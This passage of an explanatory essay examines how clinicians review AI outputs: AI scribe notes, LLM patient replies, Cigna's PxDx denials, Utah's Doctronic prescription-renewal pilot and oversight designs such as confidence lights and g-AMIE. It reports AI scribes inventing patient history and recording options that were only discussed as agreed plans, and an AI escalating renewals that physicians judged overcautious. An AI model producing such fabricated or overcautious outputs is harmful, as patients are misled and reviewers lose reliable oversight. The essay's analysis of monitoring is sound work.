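The errors they described could be serious. A scribe had added a spouse's transplant to the patient's own history, and another draft included a discussion of a different patient's chemotherapy because a nurse had come into the room to ask about it. But a clinician can spend several minutes on billing details and style without looking for mistakes like these. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) likewise found that clinicians mainly shortened and reorganised wordy drafts. It also identified a small group who edited very little and another who edited heavily.

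### What reaches the record

None of these studies counted the errors left in signed notes. As a rough illustration, if about 400 of the UC Davis drafts contained a serious error and physicians caught 60% of them, about 160 notes would have been signed with the error still in them. If they caught only a third, as physicians did with the flawed message drafts in the simulation by Biro and colleagues, the number would be about 270. The UC Davis physicians may have done much better than either rate, because they had been at the visits.

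Older software gives some reason for optimism. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites evidence that human review of notes dictated to speech-recognition software cut the share with a significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is far better than reviewers did in the experiments with wrong AI advice. But a clinician who dictates a note, unlike one who uses an AI scribe, chooses every sentence in it, so she knows what each one should say and will probably notice if one is missing.

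A less encouraging comparison comes from a scribe vendor's study of 385 consultations, cited by Fox and colleagues. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working without it found errors in 6.2%. The clinicians may have missed most of the errors, or the automated reviewer may have counted trivial ones. Both probably happened to some extent.

Some errors are obvious. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes an AI scribe in a Dutch-speaking cardiology clinic that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", which means plant care, and the blood pressure drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient was having no fun. The scribe also wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient described a history of cancer. A tired cardiologist could easily leave that sentence in, because it reads like ordinary medical advice.

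*Beyond Time Saved* warns that routine review can also miss when details of patients' social circumstances and their own explanations of their illness gradually disappear from the record. No single note looks wrong without them, so a doctor may notice only months later that a patient's record no longer mentions who looks after her at home.

An uncorrected error can also create work for people who weren't at the visit. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* (Preston, Habli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scribe that records something the doctor and patient only discussed as something they agreed. Suppose a doctor wonders aloud whether to repeat a scan in six weeks, and the note lists the scan as part of the plan. A receptionist who finds no matching order then has to work out whether the note is wrong or the order is missing, without having heard the conversation.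 The clinic may record this as administrative work, although the receptionist spent the time checking the AI's note.

### Replies to patients

LLMs also draft replies to the messages patients send their doctors. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia et al., 2024) describes an early live test at Stanford in which clinicians used about 20% of the drafts on average. They reported feeling less burdened but didn't spend less time on messages. The models were much weaker than today's, so doctors may now use a larger share.

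*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), a controlled study in India, gives a more detailed picture of what doctors do with drafts. Nine eye surgeons answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft by GPT-4o and a third told the software what to change. This wasn't live work, but the questions came from a chatbot that Indian patients had used.

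The surgeons who could edit the drafts directly changed only 34 of 144 (24%) and submitted the rest untouched. When they gave the software instructions instead, they changed 35%. Across both methods they made 63 deletions, 43 additions, 27 corrections and nine wording changes. Most deletions removed detail that the surgeons thought would confuse patients. They also adapted the answers to India, for example by changing dollars to rupees and telling patients to avoid dust.

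Some of the corrections were important. A surgeon changed one draft answer, on whether surgeons put a needle in the eye during the operation, from no to yes because some steps use needles. Another draft included an instruction to eat nothing for six hours beforehand, which is the rule for general anaesthesia. Cataract patients usually have a local anaesthetic, and the surgeon who corrected the draft said two hours was enough.

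The surgeons also let through advice that they wouldn't have given. One of them would tell patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but approved a draft that said one week because it was "not completely wrong". The patient can't tell that the surgeon who approved the answer disagrees with it.

Still, other surgeons, who didn't know how each answer was written, rated the edited and unedited drafts together higher for accuracy, completeness and safety than the answers surgeons wrote themselves. They rated 14 of the answers written from scratch as harmful, compared with 7 from direct editing and 5 from the instruction method, counting drafts that surgeons left unchanged. Answers written from scratch averaged only about 90 characters, compared with well over 300 for those based on drafts.

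So sending most drafts unedited may be reasonable when the drafts are good. But those ratings measure the average quality of the answers, and a hospital that relies on the surgeons to catch a rare dangerous draft needs to know what share of such drafts they miss. The study can't show this because it didn't plant errors.

### Signing in batches

The best-known case of reviewers approving decisions without checking them comes from health insurance. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation by Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong. It described PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system at the American insurer Cigna.

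A claim for payment carries one code for the test or treatment and another for the patient's diagnosis. For each procedure in its PxDx system, Cigna had a list of the diagnoses for which it would pay. PxDx compared the claim's codes with this list, and when they didn't match, it marked the claim for denial on the grounds that the procedure wasn't medically necessary. Doctors who worked for Cigna then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

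Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Five minutes a claim would have taken 25,000 hours. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

Cigna disputed the account. It said PxDx was a simple way to match codes, did not use AI, and helped pay doctors faster for common, fairly inexpensive procedures. It also said the review took place after treatment, so it didn't deny anyone care. The timing does affect the kind of harm involved, although a patient whose claim fails may have to pay the bill.

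Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their legal claims and let others go ahead. The judge ruled on whether the patients had alleged enough to continue, not on whether Cigna had wrongly denied their insurance claims.

PxDx is a fair example of signing without checking, even though Cigna is right that it is a much simpler technology than an LLM. The doctor using it was in the same position as the doctor with the renewal button: the software had already reached a conclusion, the doctor saw no evidence from outside it, and the decision went out under the doctor's name. PxDx is in one respect the clearer example, because nobody can read 50 explanations in ten seconds, whereas a doctor who approves an LLM's mistake may have read a persuasive explanation and believed it.

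One advantage of rules is that the same two codes always give the same result, so Cigna could check the list once and know how the software would treat every later claim. A doctor who looked at each claim would add little by only comparing the codes again. She would be useful for finding the patient with an unusual reason for needing the test, which would be in the medical record. An LLM can make a new mistake in every case, so signing its outputs in batches would be riskier than doing the same with a rule's outputs, if the decisions were equally important.

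Insurance also differs from a clinic in who benefits. A denial saves the insurer money, so a doctor who overturns one costs her employer money. The 1.2 seconds show that the doctors' signatures gave no information about whether the denials were right, but not how many were wrong.

### Reports that doctors checked in full

A small study of chronic disease shows the opposite behaviour. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that drafts reports for patients on how well they are keeping to their treatment. It uses their medication lists, readings from devices such as blood pressure monitors, and a short dialogue with them. Each section of the draft appears beside a chart of the data behind it, so the doctor can compare the two without opening another screen.

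Three physicians reviewed 24 of these reports. They rated the drafts about as highly as the reports they normally wrote, changed an estimated 8.3% of the content and found one minor safety concern. They didn't think that the AI had saved them any time, rating it an average of 4.79 on a scale where 5 meant that a report took as much effort as writing it themselves. Their usual reports took 15 minutes or more.

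Zhang and colleagues describe an "accountability paradox" in which the drafts were good, but the physicians felt they had to check everything because they were responsible for it. This doesn't seem like much of a paradox, since the physicians couldn't know that a draft was good until they had checked it. Checking a draft also took about as long as writing it.

The evidence is thin, because there were only three physicians and nobody timed them. One thought the system made the work slower, while another thought it might have helped slightly. The study also doesn't show that the checking was worthwhile. Finding no serious errors in 24 reports is compatible with a serious error rate as high as 12%, even if the physicians missed nothing. The study does show that physicians can resist the tendency to approve, at least in a pilot with 24 cases and charts next to the text. Most of the cases were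 also urgent, which gave the physicians a good reason to be careful.

### Time saved and time spent checking

The time AI saves is often time the doctor would have needed to check its work. Suppose a doctor takes six minutes to handle a renewal herself, and five minutes to check the chatbot's version against the transcript and the patient's record. If she checks it properly, she saves one minute. If she reads only the summary and approves it in ten seconds, she saves almost six minutes, but five of them come from skipping the check. On the clinic's timesheet, skipping the check would look like the better result.

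In the Indian study, surgeons took 52 seconds on average to write an answer from scratch and 28 seconds when they were given a draft. But when they edited the draft, they took 50 seconds, almost as long as writing from scratch. The drafts they left unchanged must have taken about 21 seconds each, so nearly all the time saved came from those.

| Work | Time without the software's output | Time with it | Checking |
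|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic-disease reports | 15 minutes or more | About the same, in the physicians' judgment | Physicians felt they had to check everything |
| Unedited answers about cataract surgery | 52 seconds (average for all questions) | About 21 seconds | Enough time to read the draft once |
| PxDx denials | Not reported | 1.2 seconds | None of the patient's file |

Twenty-one seconds may be enough. The drafts were about 60 words long, and a surgeon who performs at least ten cataract operations a week doesn't need to look up whether the operation involves a needle. She can check a general answer against her own knowledge as she reads it, but she would have to look up a particular patient's potassium level.

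Scribes can save some time without giving up the check because a doctor who remembers the visit can read a note faster than she can write one. The cardiology clinic measured about 30% less documentation time per visit when it first evaluated its scribe. If a note used to take ten minutes, that would leave seven to review the draft. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft, so a 30% saving is compatible with real review, but a 90% saving would not be, since it would leave only one minute.

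The time saved rarely becomes spare time for the doctor. Preston and colleagues argue that the promise of faster documentation pressures clinicians to check quickly, until careful review starts to look like unnecessary delay. If the clinic fills the saved minutes with more patients, the doctor has more notes to review, reviews them later in the day, and may confuse patients with similar complaints, such as sore knees.

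Preston and colleagues' commentary doesn't measure how much this pressure weakens review. A hospital could find out by timing its doctors' reviews and comparing a sample of signed notes with recordings of the visits. If reviews get shorter but the notes stay just as accurate, the scribe has improved or the doctors have become more efficient. If the notes become less accurate, the hospital is saving time in a way that puts patients at risk.

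### Monitoring after launch

Few hospitals seem to look this closely. In a review of 12 clinical AI deployments described in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the software after it went live, although nearly all had involved doctors during development and testing.

Yesil goes too far in concluding from this that human oversight vanishes at launch. Twelve deployments are a small sample, and a published account may leave out some of what a hospital does. The doctors may also have kept approving individual outputs, though a hospital couldn't tell from those approvals alone whether the software had got worse or its reviewers had stopped reading.

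*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites somewhat better results from a larger, national sample of US hospitals, in which 58.1% monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024. Most of these had no continuous way to detect drift, a gradual change in how well the software performs. These results are compatible with those from the smaller sample, because a hospital's technical staff can monitor software without any formal role for the clinicians who use it.

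UC Davis plans long-term monitoring of its AI scribe. Taylor and colleagues propose tracking how many notes physicians edit heavily and how many they don't edit at all, since a change could be an early sign that physicians have become less vigilant. This would take little extra work because the vendor already collects the data. But technical problems during the pilot meant that the hospital got editing data for only 960 of the 7,545 notes, so the data collection would have to become more reliable.

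## What has Utah's AI prescription pilot shown about review?

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions by chatting with an AI from the company Doctronic. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, co-founder Matt Pavelle said doctors were still in the loop, "but the AI is still doing all the work". The pilot is therefore a real version of the invented renewal clinic, and the state has published some of its results.

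Normally, only licensed professionals can prescribe drugs in Utah. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs a "regulatory sandbox", in which it can set aside rules for one company for a limited time if the agency that enforces them agrees. The terms for Doctronic are in its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties had signed by late October 2025 despite its title. Doctronic's proposal, attached to the agreement, cites the company's study of 500 urgent-care video and phone consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The study measured agreement, and it tested the AI on new complaints rather than prescription renewals.

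### From pill bottle to pharmacy

A patient opens a free account and proves her identity through an outside service. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose, checks that the name on the label is hers, and then queries Surescripts, a network with records of the prescriptions pharmacies have filled. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.

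Next, the chatbot asks the patient what the drug is for, whether it works, whether she has new side effects or allergies, what else she takes, and whether her health has changed. If the answers fit the clinical guidelines, the AI recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it escalates the case to a physician. The AI can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid.

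The patient can also ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist, who can see that the renewal came from an AI, can refer it to a Doctronic physician. The workflow in the agreement has no step for telling the doctor who originally prescribed the drug, so the patient's own doctor may not know about the renewal. That doctor is the most likely to know about a recent hospital visit or a worrying blood test, but has no set part in the review.

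### What the system can see

The woman in the invented example took lisinopril, and a heart clinic had added spironolactone. Both drugs were on Doctronic's original list. Unlike the invented chatbot, the pilot has Surescripts as a protection. If she had collected the spironolactone from a pharmacy, it would probably appear there, even if the AI ignored her remark about a water pill. A system that checked every drug listed there for interactions should catch the combination.

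But Surescripts would not contain her potassium level. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists what a full patient record may add to a pharmacy record:

- laboratory results and blood pressure readings
- new diagnoses, such as kidney disease, that the patient may not mention
- bad reactions to a drug after a single dose
- discharge summaries and specialists' notes, which may show that another doctor has stopped the drug
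- the doctor's own concerns and plans for monitoring

The chatbot asks whether the patient has had the blood tests she needs, but she may remember having blood drawn without knowing the results.

Missing data also weaken the rule that sends difficult cases to a doctor. In an August 2026 critique in JAMA Internal Medicine, summarised in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues note that public materials do not show that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. They write that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see". For example, the AI must escalate a case when it receives conflicting information. If a patient says she is well but a blood test suggests otherwise, the AI cannot detect the conflict unless someone gives it the test result.

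The Office replies in its memorandum that the list of drugs excludes those that need routine laboratory monitoring. This seems inconsistent with the list, which includes the diabetes drug metformin, cited by the Office as an example of a drug for which kidney tests matter. The list also includes the thyroid drug levothyroxine, which Nonalgorithmic notes needs blood tests for safe use. Later in the memorandum, the Office proposes requiring recent laboratory results for three drugs that prevent blood clots and for the diuretic chlorthalidone, but not for lisinopril or spironolactone.

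### Three phases of review

Part 3C of the proposal, which is Schedule B of the agreement, sets out how review changes as the pilot proceeds:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before anything goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

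Under the agreement, clinicians in phase two must review prescriptions soon after the AI issues them. The state described phase two the same way when it wrote to its medical board in April 2026. Fierce Healthcare incorrectly describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases; the agreement sets a sample of that size for phase three.

Phase two requires as much work from physicians per case as phase one, but it protects the patient less, because she may already have taken the pills when a physician finds a mistake. Part 3C sets no deadline for the review.

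The condition for leaving phase one has changed. The original agreement required 250 patients in total, although Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a group of medicines can now move to phase two once the pilot has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the Office approves. This is an improvement, since 250 successful renewals of cholesterol drugs would show little about blood thinners. Even so, as in the invented clinic, 250 cases without an error would still be consistent with an error rate of 1.2% or more.

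The agreement is vaguer about how well the AI must perform. Part 3C lists "physician concordance", the rate at which physicians agree with the AI, as a benchmark but sets no minimum. The monthly reports must include this rate. They don't have to estimate how many wrong renewals the physicians miss, though the Office can ask for more data.

A physician's name stays on the prescription in every phase, but in phases two and three that physician may have approved only the protocol the AI follows, not the particular renewal. The state agreed not to discipline a Doctronic clinician merely for being the named prescriber, as long as she doesn't deal directly with the patient or another health care provider. A physician who phoned the patient to check the AI's account would therefore lose that protection. This is an odd condition for a safety pilot, although she might not need the protection, because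 she would be practising medicine in the usual way.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, all from phase one. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. In the remaining 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result.

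A second physician then reviewed those 9%. Fierce Healthcare reports that in 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered. Pavelle's company has since cited the 97% as its rate of agreement with human doctors.

In 1,000 cases, these percentages would work out as follows:

| AI's decision | What the physicians concluded | Cases |
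|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | First physician approved; no second review | 655 |
| | First wanted more information; second approved | 43 |
| | Neither approved | 22 |
| Escalate (280) | Escalation was appropriate | 193 |
| | Escalation was too cautious | 87 |

Any missed errors would be among the 655 renewals in the first row. If the AI recommended a dangerous renewal and the first physician approved it, the case counted as agreement and no second physician saw it. The published percentages would be the same whether none of those 655 renewals was wrong or 50 were.

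The second review covered only cases where the first physician had objected to the AI's decision, so it could only raise the agreement rate. By this method, two physicians who each approved 91% of renewals at random would produce an even higher rate, about 99%.

The results suggest that the first physicians objected to renewals that were more doubtful than most. The second physicians approved only about two thirds of the disputed renewals, while the first physicians had approved about 91% of renewals in general. If the first physicians had objected at random, the two rates should have been about the same. However, the second physicians may also have been more careful because they knew a colleague had objected.

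The 43 cases in which the second physician overruled the first are harder to interpret. Doctors differ in how cautious they are, and Fierce Healthcare describes the disagreement as expected. But a physician who asks for a blood test before renewing a drug is trying to verify the AI's account. If a colleague relies on that account to decide the test isn't needed, the renewal counts towards the 97% without anyone learning what the test would have shown.

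The physicians also worked for Doctronic. The company wants to reach the later phases, and that depends on figures its own staff produced. This doesn't mean the physicians approved renewals they thought were unsafe, and they objected often enough to inconvenience the company. Neither report gives the number of cases behind the percentages, so readers can't work out how precise they are.

A fairer test would have taken little more work. For every 1,000 cases, second physicians read 65 disputed renewals. If they had also blindly re-reviewed 65 randomly chosen approvals, they could have roughly estimated how many errors the first physicians missed.

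Physicians thought that 31% of the escalations were too cautious. The Office said in its data sheet that it was in no hurry to reduce overcaution, which it called "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more.

If the company tuned the AI to eliminate every escalation that physicians called too cautious, it would recommend renewal in about 81% of cases instead of 72%. The added cases would be ones the AI had previously escalated, and the tuning might also let through some that were rightly escalated. A physician would still see them all in phase one, but later they would go straight to the pharmacy, so the company would need to test the new settings before relying on results from the old ones. The Stanford scholar Michelle Mello warned about a similar problem in *Utah's Experiment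 With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (JAMA Health Forum, 2026). TechTarget reports that she used the term "scope creep" for the risk that, once customers have accepted an AI system, its vendor may be able to change it a great deal with less scrutiny than it had at the start.

### 2,317 requests

In October 2026, the public radio station KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project published newer figures that Doctronic had reported to the state. According to Nonalgorithmic, patients made 2,317 refill requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, physicians flagged safety concerns and both reviewers disagreed with the AI.

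The completion rate and the May percentages probably have different denominators. Fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests were completed, which is under 26%. In the May results, the AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, which would be about 1,670 requests. A request can fail before the AI makes any clinical decision, for instance because the software can't read the label or match the patient's name. If the 2,317 include such requests and the May percentages cover only cases that reached a decision, both figures can be right. In that case, roughly 1,500 requests ended without a clinical decision, which matters for the claim that the service improves access to medicines.

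The number of renewals the AI recommended is also a better denominator for the 13 flags than the number of requests, because physicians can't disagree with a renewal that the AI never recommended. If it recommended about 600, the rate was a little over 2%, compared with 0.6% of all 2,317 requests. This fits the May results, in which about 3% of recommended renewals were approved by neither physician. That figure can be higher because a physician may withhold approval to get more information without having a safety concern.

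Two per cent is also the minimum rate at which the AI made recommendations that these physicians would have judged unsafe. The figure excludes unsafe renewals that the first physician approved, or that the second approved after the first objected.

These 13 cases are also the best evidence that review in the pilot did some good. Physicians could stop these prescriptions because they were reviewing renewals before they went out. Under the phase-two rules, all 13 would have reached the pharmacy before a physician reviewed them. It is unclear how serious they were. In a status report on the Doctronic agreement after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it knew of no serious safety incidents and that the company had rated its disagreements with physicians as no more than "minor-to-moderate risk". The ratings covered only disagreements, so, like the 97%, they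 cannot reveal errors in cases where the physician agreed with the AI.

Doctronic has also said there were no adverse events. With fewer than 600 completed renewals, a serious harm that occurs once in 1,000 would probably not have occurred yet. The company must report the harms it learns of, but it may not learn of a patient who falls ill two months after a renewal and goes to a hospital that has never heard of Doctronic.

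The original list divides its drugs into nine groups. With fewer than 600 completed renewals, at most two groups could have reached 250 by the end of September, unless the state also counts prescriptions that physicians issued after an escalation. In July, the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that doctors were reviewing every order and that the company expected to switch to fully automated refills soon. The latest firm reports therefore put the pilot in phase one. Its original term ended in October 2026, and the Office had to decide whether to extend it. The service still appeared to be available in November.

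### The call to suspend the pilot

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They wrote that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, because the dose may need to change or a new drug may interact with the old one. Without that reassessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also objected that they had learned of the pilot only after it had started.

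Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) notes that the AMA and the American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine specialists, have also warned against AI prescriptions. In his essay *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania calls the state's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook". He wants AI to meet a common standard before it practises, much as doctors must qualify for a licence, but he doesn't oppose AI prescribing itself.

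The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce said that a physician was reviewing every refill decision, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". It had no basis for that certainty, because nobody had measured how many unsafe renewals the physicians caught. The department also invited the board to help assess the pilot by looking at how often physicians agreed with the AI, but the agreement rate would not have shown how many they caught either.

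The board's complaint about consultation had some merit. The department replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, and the Office later added that clinical experts had removed some of the riskier drugs from the list. But those experts had missed or accepted the risks of flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, and left it on the list. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns in public, the Office proposed removing flecainide, and it is now off the list.

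The board's argument is weaker when it compares the pilot with careful reassessment. The Office argues in its memorandum that covering doctors often process refill requests without looking closely at recent tests, though it acknowledges there is little precise national data on this. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorisation. An AI that asks every patient about side effects and new medicines might do better than a tired doctor who rushes through forty requests in an evening.

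The pilot has no comparison group, so nobody knows how Doctronic's 2% rate of safety concerns compares with the rate for ordinary renewals. The state could give the same two-physician review to a few hundred ordinary renewals from Utah clinics. If both physicians had safety concerns about 4% of those, Doctronic's rate would look good, but if they had concerns about 0.2%, the board would have been right to want the pilot stopped.

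### Access and patient records

Utah is running the pilot mainly because people go without medicines when renewing them is difficult. The Office cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and says that new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment. It also cites an estimate linking 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, which includes patients who can't afford the drug as well as those who have run out of refills. Easier renewals could therefore prevent only some of these deaths, though they would clearly help a patient who has run out of blood pressure tablets.

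Because of this concern about access, the Office rejected a rule that would have let the AI renew a prescription only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's record from another provider or the patient accepted a free video or phone appointment with a Doctronic clinician. In May, it instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to do one or the other and document their reasons if they declined both.

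The Office concedes that long-term records matter most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats, and that emergency doctors and pharmacists, unlike a chatbot, can see the patient in person. But the 22.1% is weaker evidence for its argument about access than it appears, because a patient without a doctor could still have used the service under the strict rule by accepting the free appointment. The rule would have excluded only patients who refused the appointment and whose records Doctronic couldn't get.

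The Office also gave a circular reason, saying that compulsory records would add little safety partly because a physician already reviewed every renewal in phase one. The physician had to work from what the AI had gathered, and she asked for something more in 9% of the recommended renewals. Phase one is also temporary, but the rule on records would presumably continue into the later phases, when no physician sees the renewal before it goes out.

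### Outside reviewers

Utah has responded to some of the criticism. The Office set up a working group with the medical board and proposed removing a clause in Doctronic's terms that disclaimed liability for malpractice. In *Healthcare AI*, slides prepared for the board, the State of Utah said an independent evaluation of the pilot had begun. By October, according to Nonalgorithmic, ten volunteer clinicians were reviewing Doctronic's figures.

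How useful this is depends on what the volunteers examine. Recalculating the agreement rates would only confirm the company's arithmetic, and reading only the disputed cases would repeat the selection that hid the first physicians' mistakes. They would learn much more from reading a random sample of approved renewals alongside each patient's full record. According to the slides, physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The May results can't support that comparison, because second physicians saw only the renewals that the first had objected to, and they disagreed with most of those objections.

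In October, Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state had also started pilots that go beyond renewals, including acne treatment and physical therapy after childbirth. The Office set stricter rules for these pilots than in the original Doctronic agreement. Two physicians must review and approve every AI-generated prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. Before a company can switch to reviewing prescriptions afterwards, physicians and the AI must agree in at least 95% of hundreds of cases, and the AI must not have missed any of the conditions that should make it stop. A severe adverse event returns the whole system to full review.

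Having two physicians read every case would fix the main flaw in the May results, as long as neither knows what the other decided. The Office calls the physicians independent, which should at least mean they decide without that knowledge. They could still make the same mistake if both rely on the AI's account of the patient. The 95% threshold also needs a clear definition, because Doctronic would miss it with 91% if only the first physician's decisions counted, but meet it with 97% if one approval out of two were enough.

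## Which designs keep reviewers checking?

Utah's newer pilots guard against careless review by adding a second physician, which doubles the work. Other designs use one reviewer and try to improve her checking by changing what she sees or which cases she gets.

### Warning lights beside the AI's answer

A nudge changes how people see a choice without removing any options. Qazi and colleagues had shown that wrong advice from ChatGPT misleads AI-trained doctors, and they then tested a nudge in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians each worked through six vignettes and could open a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each one. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

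One group saw the recommendations alone. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, and a coloured light for each recommendation. The trial's registration, also titled *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, explains the colours. Three LLMs, including GPT-5.1, rate their confidence in the recommendation. The light is red if their average confidence is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher but under 100%, and green if it is 100%. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 55% would average 80% and turn the light red.

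Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This figure averages over sound and flawed recommendations, but a clinic would need to know the effect on each. Half the recommendations in the trial were flawed, so if the nudge made no difference when the advice was right, it must have raised scores by about 15 points when the advice was wrong. But it could also have made physicians doubt good advice. If it lowered their scores by 4 points on the sound recommendations, it must have raised them by about 19 on the flawed ones. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, those same two effects would lower the average score by almost 3 points.

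The trial's design also favored the warning light, because the researchers had planted the errors and GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it hadn't made. In a clinic it would be rating its own advice, and the other two models might share its mistakes, since LLMs learn from much of the same text. A wrong answer could then appear under an orange or green light, giving the doctor a reason to check it less carefully.

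Suppose the invented renewal clinic adds such a light. Of the AI's 50 errors in 1,000 renewals, 35 get a red light and 15 don't. The doctor checks the red cases closely and catches 80% of the errors there, but without a warning she catches only 20% of the others. She catches 31 errors in total, or 62%, barely more than the 60% she caught without the light.

Reading the light takes seconds, so the doctor spends most of the time examining the red cases. If the light also turns red for 95 of the 950 correct renewals, the doctor has 130 cases to examine. At five minutes each, that takes almost 11 hours, compared with 83 hours to examine all 1,000 as closely.

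### Taking the history without giving advice

A chatbot can interview the patient and still leave the decision to a physician if the patient hears no diagnosis until the physician has reviewed the case. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues tested this arrangement in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), using g-AMIE, a Google system built on the LLM Gemini 2.0 Flash.

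g-AMIE takes a history by text, asks further questions to tell the likely diagnoses apart, and then summarises what it has heard so that the patient can correct it. A separate AI agent checks every message before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individual medical advice. After the interview, g-AMIE drafts a clinical note with a diagnosis and plan, along with a message to the patient. The physician sees the transcript, the note and the message side by side. She can edit the drafts, and then she either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

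In the test, actors played patients in 60 scenarios. g-AMIE, an early-career primary care physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant each interviewed every actor. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview, and independent physicians judged the results.

g-AMIE asked about 64% of the warning symptoms on the examiners' lists, compared with 40% and 52% in the two human groups. An AI grader found its leading diagnosis correct in 81.7% of cases, against 53.3% for the physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Vedadi and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking. Doctors normally explain their thinking as they go, and these had no training in interviewing by text while keeping their conclusions to themselves.

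Reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnosis in four of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. Edits improved 12 diagnoses when the interviewer was a physician and 10 when the interviewer was a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The arithmetic of review predicts this pattern for a better draft. Vedadi and colleagues add that regression to the mean could explain some of the pattern, because unusually good drafts tend to look worse on a second rating and unusually poor ones better.

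The reviewing physicians were better at catching invented facts, which they consistently corrected. g-AMIE and the human interviewers all sometimes recorded things the patient hadn't said, or left out things the patient had. In one case, g-AMIE missed a pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. The reviewers had the transcript next to the note, so they could look up what the patient had said, but they couldn't settle whether a diagnosis was right that way.

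Correcting details wasn't enough to make the final decision sound. The reviewers sent g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 cases. Independent physicians approved the reviewer's decision in only 30 cases. In 26, they thought the reviewer hadn't edited the message appropriately, and in four, they thought the reviewer had too little information. Some of this may be ordinary disagreement between doctors, since the scenarios didn't specify which tests or services were available locally.

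Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. That is a modest saving, and the reviewers found the work demanding, partly because g-AMIE's notes were long. But they could do it at any time of day. Vedadi and colleagues contrast this with Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth platform Alan, where a general practitioner has to rate every reply within 15 minutes.

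Holding back advice keeps the patient from acting on an unreviewed answer, but it doesn't protect the physician from automation bias, because she sees the AI's diagnosis before forming her own. She also can't check answers to questions that g-AMIE never asked. In interviews, the reviewers said they wanted more flexible ways to contact the patient, which the doctor in the renewal clinic also needed.

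### The clinician works and the AI checks

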